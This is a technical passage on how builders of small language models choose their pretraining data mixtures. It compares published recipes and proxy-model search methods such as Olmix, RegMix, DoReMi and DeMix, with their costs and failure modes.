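All five models start training on a mixture with at least 70% web and general text. In the two whose later stages appear in the table, the share of code then rises, and SmolLM3's share of mathematics more than quadruples. Mathematics also made up a much larger share of MobileLLM-R1's data later in training.

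SmolLM3's shares of code and mathematics were higher at the end of training than over the whole run, which works out to about 14% code and 5% mathematics. The long first stage had low shares of both but still supplied 63% of the code tokens and 41% of the mathematics tokens. Using the stage 3 mixture from start to finish would be a very different recipe.

Builders differ most on code, which ranges from nothing to 23% in the first stage. Much of this difference comes from the models' purposes, since Mellum2 is meant to be strong at programming and LilMoo to be good at Hindi. Mathematics also varies, from 1.3 to 12%. Olmo 3 is the only one of the five with a large separate share of academic PDFs.

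The reasons for holding back good data also differ. Hugging Face saves small, high-quality datasets for annealing because late data strongly influences the finished model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* agrees that models are most sensitive to data quality at that stage, but says curated data is left out of the first phase because it works less well during warm-up, while the learning rate is still rising. But warm-up is usually a tiny part of a run (2,000 steps out of several million for SmolLM3), so this reason would justify only a short delay.

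### Which shares did anyone test?

Common practice is weak evidence of the best choice, because builders tested only some of these shares. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face tested the ratio of FineWeb-Edu to DCLM, the share of code, and the share of multilingual text. It chose 12% multilingual text because this improved performance in other languages without lowering English scores. It set mathematics at 3% because the supply of data was limited. It reused its main web, code and mathematics datasets from SmolLM2. Its annealing tests for the later stages compared datasets more than shares.

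The Olmo 3 team used many small models to search for its main data shares, a method covered in the next section. Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues compared whole mixtures, but their ten finalists performed too similarly to rank.

The recipes also share methods and datasets. *IMU-1* credits SmolLM2 for its tightening filters and its method of selecting code. It also uses FineMath, as do SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and LilMoo. When several builders start from the same datasets and the same earlier recipe, their agreement may reflect one team's decisions and how much good data is available.

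*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* contains a rare comparison of published mixtures on equal terms. Its baselines are identical models trained on C4 and on the first-stage mixtures of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Marin. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over checkpoints from the second half of a 21-billion-token run.

| Mixture | ARC, easier part | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
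|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text only) | 37.6 | 42.2 | 68.8 | 33.6 |
| SmolLM3 | 57.4 | 39.5 | 66.8 | 38.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 39.8 | 35.0 | 64.0 | 35.7 |
| Marin | 56.0 | 41.6 | 68.1 | 44.0 |

Across the ten benchmarks, the Marin mixture averaged 52.5, SmolLM3's 51.1 and Olmo 3's 45.9. None of them covers programming or mathematical problem-solving, so the average favours a mixture heavy in web text, like Marin's.

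The gap between SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 is harder to explain by their domain shares. Their web shares differ by only about 3 points and their code shares by 5, yet their ARC-Easy scores differ by almost 18 points. The particular web pages probably matter more than the percentages. The Olmo 3 sample, or the way these runs used it, may also be flawed. With that sample, the HellaSwag score rose by only 0.2 points when the model grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters, while with C4 it rose by 5.8.

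The runs were also less than 1% as long as the training these mixtures were designed for. The Olmo 3 mixture may do much better over trillions of tokens, but these runs provide no evidence that copying its percentages would help a builder training on 20 billion tokens.

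## Choosing weights with small test runs

The Olmo 3 team chose its main mixture by searching with small models, and most current methods for setting shares work in a similar way. The builder trains many small models, called proxy models, on different mixtures and uses their results to predict how untried mixtures would perform. The builder then trains the real model on the mixture with the best prediction. For a handful of domains, the search can cost less than a hundred dollars. It is less certain that the chosen mixture beats a sensible even spread across the domains.

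### How the search works

*RegMix* (2024), which several later methods build on, assumes that mixtures keep the same ranking when models are larger or train for longer. It tested this by training models with 1 million, 60 million, 280 million and 1 billion parameters on the same 64 mixtures, and found high rank correlations between the sizes.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version they developed for Olmo 3. Its steps are:

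1. List the domains and count the tokens available in each. Set the token budget of the final run and the maximum number of passes over any domain.
2. Draw random mixtures centred on the natural proportions, which are each domain's share of all the available text.
3. Train one proxy model on each mixture, keeping model size and token budget fixed.
4. Measure each proxy's bits per byte on the correct answers to every benchmark task.
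5. For each task, fit a formula that predicts bits per byte from the shares.
6. Find the mixture with the lowest average prediction, subject to the limit on passes and a penalty for straying from the natural proportions.
7. Train the final model on that mixture.

Someone still has to choose the tasks, and a different list would lead to a different "best" mixture. Chen, Murray and colleagues averaged 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering, counting each programming language and each part of MMLU as a separate task.

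### What Olmix found

To test these steps, the team divided the DCLM web dataset into 24 topics and trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Proxies with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as the large models, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, while proxies with 1 million parameters reached only 0.73. If the scores followed a bell curve, the proxies would rank about 86% and 77% of pairs of mixtures correctly.

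*RegMix* seems to contradict this because it reported using proxies of 1 million parameters, but Chen, Murray and colleagues found in its public code that those models were closer to 15 million. For their own work, they settled on proxies of 30 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens.

The team recommends at least $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ domains, which is 18 runs for five domains and 75 for 24. The formula in step 5 is the exponential mixing law described earlier, which needs at least $m+1$ runs for a unique fit. With 75 or more runs over the 24 topics, the law predicted results better than the alternatives, including the decision trees that *RegMix* uses. The decision trees needed more than 118 runs to fit well.

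Fitting a separate formula for each task gave a final model with 0.765 bits per byte, compared with 0.774 for one formula fitted to the average. Limiting repetition worked best when done only in step 6. When the team also excluded mixtures with too much repetition from the proxy runs, the result worsened from 0.765 to 0.786, probably because the proxies then covered too narrow a range of mixtures.

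The limit strongly affects the chosen weights. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, lead author Mayee Chen said that removing the two-pass limit raised the share of web pages about software development from under 10% to about 35%.

The best-known Olmix result, an 11.6% improvement in average bits per byte over natural proportions, comes from a more complicated experiment that simulated how datasets change while a team prepares a model. The researchers began with the 24 web topics, then added programming languages, mathematics and scientific papers, revised one source, removed another and split the PDFs by topic. The final collection had 64 domains.

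Repeating the whole search after each of the five changes would have taken a lot of compute, so the team froze the ratios among unaffected domains and treated those domains as one. Suppose three domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a builder adds a fourth. A search over the old group and the new domain might give the group 40% and the new domain 60%. The final shares are then 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

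| Method | Proxy runs in total | Improvement over natural proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the full search each time | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reuse most old ratios | 272 | 12.0% |
| Reuse all unaffected ratios | 216 | 11.6% |

Reuse works less well when new data serves the same purpose as old data. After the team added source code, for example, the best share for web pages about software development fell. The method in the middle row of the table therefore recalculates that share too.

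The team's best mixture matched the final result of natural proportions in about a third as many training steps. This is a large gain, but over a weak baseline, because Held and colleagues found that natural proportions do badly when data is plentiful. The 11.6% therefore doesn't show how much Olmix would gain over a more careful simple rule.

### Why the penalty acts as a hedge

The penalty in step 6 measures how far a mixture has moved from the natural proportions:

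$$\lambda \sum_j r_j \ln \frac{r_j}{p_j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the proposed share of domain $j$, $p_j$ is its natural proportion, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The search adds this penalty to the predicted bits per byte.

Suppose the available text is 90% web pages and 10% code. With $\lambda = 0.05$, raising code to 20% adds a penalty of 0.002, and raising it to 50% instead adds 0.026. The second change is four times as large but carries more than eleven times the penalty, so extreme mixtures need much stronger evidence.

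The penalty is useful because every prediction contains some error, and a search over thousands of possible mixtures tends to pick one whose predicted score is better than its real one. In tests by Chen, Murray and colleagues, the search without a penalty found the mixture with the best predicted score, but a penalty of 0.05 produced the best 1-billion-parameter model.

The penalty also keeps every domain in the mixture. As a domain's share approaches zero, the slope of its penalty term becomes infinitely steep, so including a tiny amount always gives a lower objective value than leaving the domain out. A builder therefore keeps some of any domain whose value the tests underestimated, although the amount may be too small to be useful.

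Held and colleagues got a similar result with their portfolio formula. When they removed its penalty for concentration, the resulting mixture's average rank among 15 methods worsened from 4.1 to 8.2 when data was plentiful, and from 5.0 to 6.7 when it was scarce.

The portfolio penalty pulls the mixture towards equal shares, while the Olmix penalty pulls it towards the proportions of the data the builder has collected, which is usually mostly web text. A builder with a trusted published recipe could use its shares as $p_j$ instead, though the Olmix experiments did not test this.

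### What a search over five domains costs

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one proxy with 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \times (3 \times 10^{9}) = 5.4 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. The 18 runs for five domains take about $9.7 \times 10^{18}$, or 1.6% of the computation for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

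All 18 runs would take about seven hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Very small models rarely reach that speed, and at 10% of peak the runs would take 27 hours. At three dollars an hour, the search would cost 20 to 80 dollars, plus the cost of evaluating each model. On the gaming card that Thomas used, the runs would take about six days at that project's training speed.

The computation needed for test runs rises quickly as the data is divided into more domains. One search over 64 domains requires 195 runs, or about 18% of the computation used to train the same final model. The 832 runs in the Olmix experiment would take about 75%. A small team therefore has good reason to group its data into a few broad domains before it starts.

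### DoReMi's worst-case objective

*DoReMi* (2023) describes a method that needs only two small models and no list of benchmarks. The first, called the reference model, trains on a starting mixture. The second trains while the method keeps changing the weights of the domains, with the aim

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{w} \sum_i w_i \left[L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here $L_i(\theta)$ is the second model's loss on domain $i$, $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's loss on the same text, and $w_i$ is the domain's weight. The difference in brackets is the excess loss. Subtracting the reference loss stops a domain from gaining weight just because its text is hard for any model to predict.

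The weights sum to 1, so the maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss. Training the second model therefore aims to make that largest excess loss as small as possible. This is a formal hedge, close to minimising the maximum regret described earlier, but it compares the model with one reference model instead of the best achievable result in each domain.

The weights change gradually. At each step, the method multiplies a domain's weight by $e^{\eta x}$, where $x$ is its excess loss, or zero if the excess is negative, and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If three domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, a step with $\eta = 1$ changes their weights to 39%, 32% and 29%. The full run uses the average of each domain's weight over all the steps. In the original work, training the two small models took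 8% as much computation as training the large one.

The worst-case protection does not guarantee that the final model will do well on its worst domain, because that model trains in the ordinary way on fixed shares. The method also treats every domain as equally important, including ones that no user will need.

DoReMi's results depend heavily on the starting mixture. Held and colleagues ran it with three starting mixtures and compared the results with 12 other methods. With plentiful data, DoReMi's average ranks at the largest scale ranged from 10.3 to 13.7, compared with 3.8 for UniMax, which spreads the weights evenly and limits repetition. With scarce data, the DoReMi version that started from equal shares came last on every task.

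The weights also swing widely during training, because each batch of text gives only a noisy measure of a domain's loss. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single list of weights with a probability distribution over mixtures. A small network adjusts this distribution according to the current losses, and the average of the distribution gives the final weights. With this method, the weights settle quickly, and the search used less than 2% of DoReMi's computation.

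Their method also changes the objective from the loss on the worst domain to the loss on a chosen validation set, so the builder again has to decide what the model should be good at. In their main test, all the models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 150 billion tokens. The Bayesian method averaged 48.5% over 13 benchmarks, RegMix 48.2% and DoReMi 47.9%. A baseline labelled Pile-CC, apparently trained on web pages alone, scored 47.8% without any search. Differences this small could be noise, and none of the 13 benchmarks tests programming or solving mathematical problems.

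### Merging models instead of training them

Tiny proxies solve almost no mathematics or programming problems, so some teams use larger ones. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe DeMix, which reduces the compute that larger proxies need. They made seven copies of a model with 1.7 billion parameters that had trained on 50 billion tokens of general text. Each copy trained on another 30 billion tokens, half general text and half from one of seven candidate datasets.

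To imitate a mixture, they average the weights of the seven models. If $\Theta_i$ is the list of parameters of model $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the share of its dataset, the merged proxy is

$$\Theta = \sum_i \alpha_i \Theta_i$$

For example, if a mixture is 60% one dataset and 40% another, each parameter of the averaged model is 0.6 times its value in the first model plus 0.4 times its value in the second. Testing another mixture requires a new average and another evaluation, but no further training. The approximation works only while the models stay close to their common starting point, and in these experiments their parameters had changed by about 10%.

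To check the proxies, Li, Zhao and colleagues trained 96 real models on random mixtures. The merged proxies ranked these mixtures with an average correlation of 0.81, using 211 billion training tokens in total. Separately trained proxies needed 1,344 billion tokens to reach 0.82, and reached only 0.53 with 224 billion. The merged proxies were worse at telling good mixtures apart, and among the best quarter of the real models their correlation fell to 0.59 overall and to zero on general language tests.

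They then trained a model on each method's proposed mixture. The table gives average scores in percent. CLIMB, the NVIDIA method mentioned earlier, concentrates its later tests on promising mixtures.

| Mixture | Tokens used in the search | General | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | none | 59.0 | 18.3 | 9.6 |
| Set by hand | none | 58.1 | 24.6 | 14.2 |
| RegMix, 112 proxies | 224 billion | 58.7 | 19.1 | 14.8 |
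| CLIMB, 56 proxies | 448 billion | 58.7 | 21.1 | 16.1 |
| DeMix, 224 merged proxies | 212 billion | 58.8 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

DeMix clearly beat equal shares on code and mathematics. Its lead over the hand-set mixture depends on the scoring method. The paper ranks each result among the 96 real models, which gives DeMix an average rank of 24 and the hand-set mixture 42. But both average 32.3 across the three scores in the table. The hand-set mixture ranked lower mainly because of the general tests, where many models had such similar scores that scoring 0.6 points below DeMix put it 48 places behind.

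DeMix needs less compute than other searches that use proxies of this size, but at the training speed the paper reports, training on 211 billion tokens still takes nearly 5,000 GPU hours, far beyond the budget of most small teams. The method also tests mixtures for a phase that follows general training, so its results apply more to late training than to a whole run.

### Where small runs mislead

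The most serious known error is that a short test repeats scarce data less than the full run does. If a builder plans four passes over 2 billion tokens of mathematics, a test on a sixteenth of the budget makes only a quarter of a pass, so a high share of mathematics looks better in the test than it will be in the full run.

The remedy is to shrink the dataset along with the budget. If the budget is $T$ tokens, the domain's share is $h$ and the dataset has $n$ tokens, a test on a fraction $1/S$ of both makes

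$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S} = \frac{T h}{n}$$

passes, the same number as the full run. In the example, the builder would keep only 125 million tokens of mathematics for the test.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues measured how much this matters by mixing ordinary web pages with WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles with only 117 million tokens. They compared the best WikiText share in short runs with the best share in runs 16 times as long. For a 757-million-parameter model, the short runs were off by 75 percentage points. When the researchers matched the repetition between short and long runs, the error fell to 5 points, the step size of their search. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, it fell from 85 points to 10. Tests with a collection of medical abstracts gave similar results.

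Matching repetition made the prediction worse for the smallest model (30 million parameters), raising the error from 0.25 to 0.55. The short and full runs always used the same model size, so the study doesn't show whether matching repetition helps a tiny proxy predict the best mixture for a larger model. The researchers also judged every mixture only by its loss on the scarce text, which encourages extreme shares. A builder who also cares about web text would probably see smaller errors.

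Each short test was a series of runs, one for every share tried. Testing eight shares, each at a sixteenth of the full budget, would take half as much computation as the full run. Extrapolating from two lengths without matching repetition also worked well for the 757-million-parameter model, with an error of 0.03, but the tests for each share used 19% of the full token budget instead of 6%.

Olmix instead trains its proxies on so few tokens that they seldom repeat anything, which would normally make scarce domains look more valuable than they are. But the limit of four passes keeps the final mixture in the range where repeated text is nearly as good as new text. A builder who plans to go well beyond four passes should repeat data at the same rate in the test runs.

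Small proxies can also give misleading results because they learn less than the final model. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a mixture tuned on a small model may contain too many easy examples and too few that require complex reasoning, since the small model cannot benefit from the harder ones. Measuring bits per byte reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The assumption that rankings stay the same can fail on unusual data. In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues used only GitHub code and emails from the energy company Enron. The ranking of domains in small runs reversed with ten times as much data. RegMix's mixture averaged 33.2%, against 37.7% for hand-set weights.

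### Do automatic methods beat simple rules?

*Aioli* offers one of the broadest comparisons with equal shares. Its experiments trained models with 160 million parameters on six collections of two to seven domains. Equal shares gave a perplexity of 26.4 on the full set of seven domains, and lower values in the table are better.

| Method | Extra full-length runs | Wins against equal shares, out of six | Change in perplexity with seven domains |
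|---|---|---|---|
| Trying mixtures and keeping the best | 10 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Mixing law | 10 | 4 | +1.6 |
| Skill-It | one per domain | 5 | −0.2 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 | +0.7 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 | −0.2 |

Skill-It and DoGE, like DoReMi, adjust the shares according to how a model responds during training. Aioli does this within the final run. It trains briefly on several mixtures in turn, measures how each one changes the losses, and then shifts the shares towards the domains that reduce the total loss most. It lowered perplexity consistently, but always by less than 2%.

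DoReMi had the worst result apart from one by the mixing law, with a perplexity 6.9 points higher than equal shares gave on a mixture of web pages, code and Wikipedia. The mixing law did worse with seven domains, reaching a perplexity of 37.7 when its ten test runs had to be very short. Ten runs are barely above the minimum of eight for seven domains and far below the 24 that Olmix recommends, so this failure is better evidence of too little testing than of a flaw in the formula.

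The comparison also favours equal shares because it gives every domain equal weight when averaging perplexity. A builder who cares more about some domains than others would have more to gain from searching for weights. In the DeMix experiments, for example, equal shares did well on general language but poorly on code and mathematics.

Even good estimates of each source's usefulness may add little. The portfolio method of Held and colleagues beat UniMax in a direct comparison, but in the ranking of all 15 methods at the largest scale, UniMax had a better average rank, both with plentiful data (3.8 versus 4.1) and with scarce data (3.7 versus 5.0). A search for weights is most likely to help when natural proportions are badly unbalanced, the builder has clear targets and there are enough runs to fit the formula.

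### Zero, five or twenty runs

A builder who does no test runs can follow a published recipe or use a simple rule such as UniMax or temperature sampling. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe temperature sampling as a compromise between natural proportions and equal shares. It raises each natural proportion to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $T = 2$, natural proportions of 90, 9 and 1% become 70, 22 and 7%. The smallest domain appears seven times as often, so the builder still has to check how many times the training run repeats that domain's data. The published examples are mostly multilingual models, with values of $T$ between 1.4 and 3.3.

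A language model can also estimate how useful each source is. Held and colleagues had Llama 3 70B describe what each benchmark requires and then rate 256 documents per source from "great" to "useless". The portfolio formula with these ratings had the best average ranks at the largest scale, 3.4 with plentiful data and 2.9 with scarce data. The ratings took about half a percent of the computation needed for test runs. With plentiful data, though, UniMax did better on average across all model sizes, so the ratings are optional.

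Fitting a formula for five domains takes at least six small runs, but five can still help settle one uncertain share. The builder freezes the ratios among the other domains, as in the Olmix method for reusing ratios, and tries code at, say, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40%. This leaves two domains to balance, code and everything else, for which the mixing law needs at least three runs. Five runs are still fewer than the recommended nine, so the builder should treat the result as a range and avoid its edges. The runs would take two to eight hours on an H100.

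Twenty runs are enough for a proper search over five broad domains. All 18 proxies should include some text from every domain. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that this works better when the domains are whole sources, while leaving some out works better when they are web topics. The builder can then fit one formula per task, limit repetition to four passes and apply the penalty. Alternatively, the builder can use the same budget to choose each test based on earlier results, as ADMIRE-BayesOpt does. It found good mixtures more than five times as fast as RegMix, but that result comes from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on instructions.

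The last two of the twenty runs are best used to compare the proposed mixture directly with an even spread, on larger models if there is enough compute. If the proposed mixture clearly wins, that is a good reason to adopt it. If the two are close, the builder can average them, which keeps some of the predicted gain while halving the distance to the even spread, which doesn't rely on predictions.
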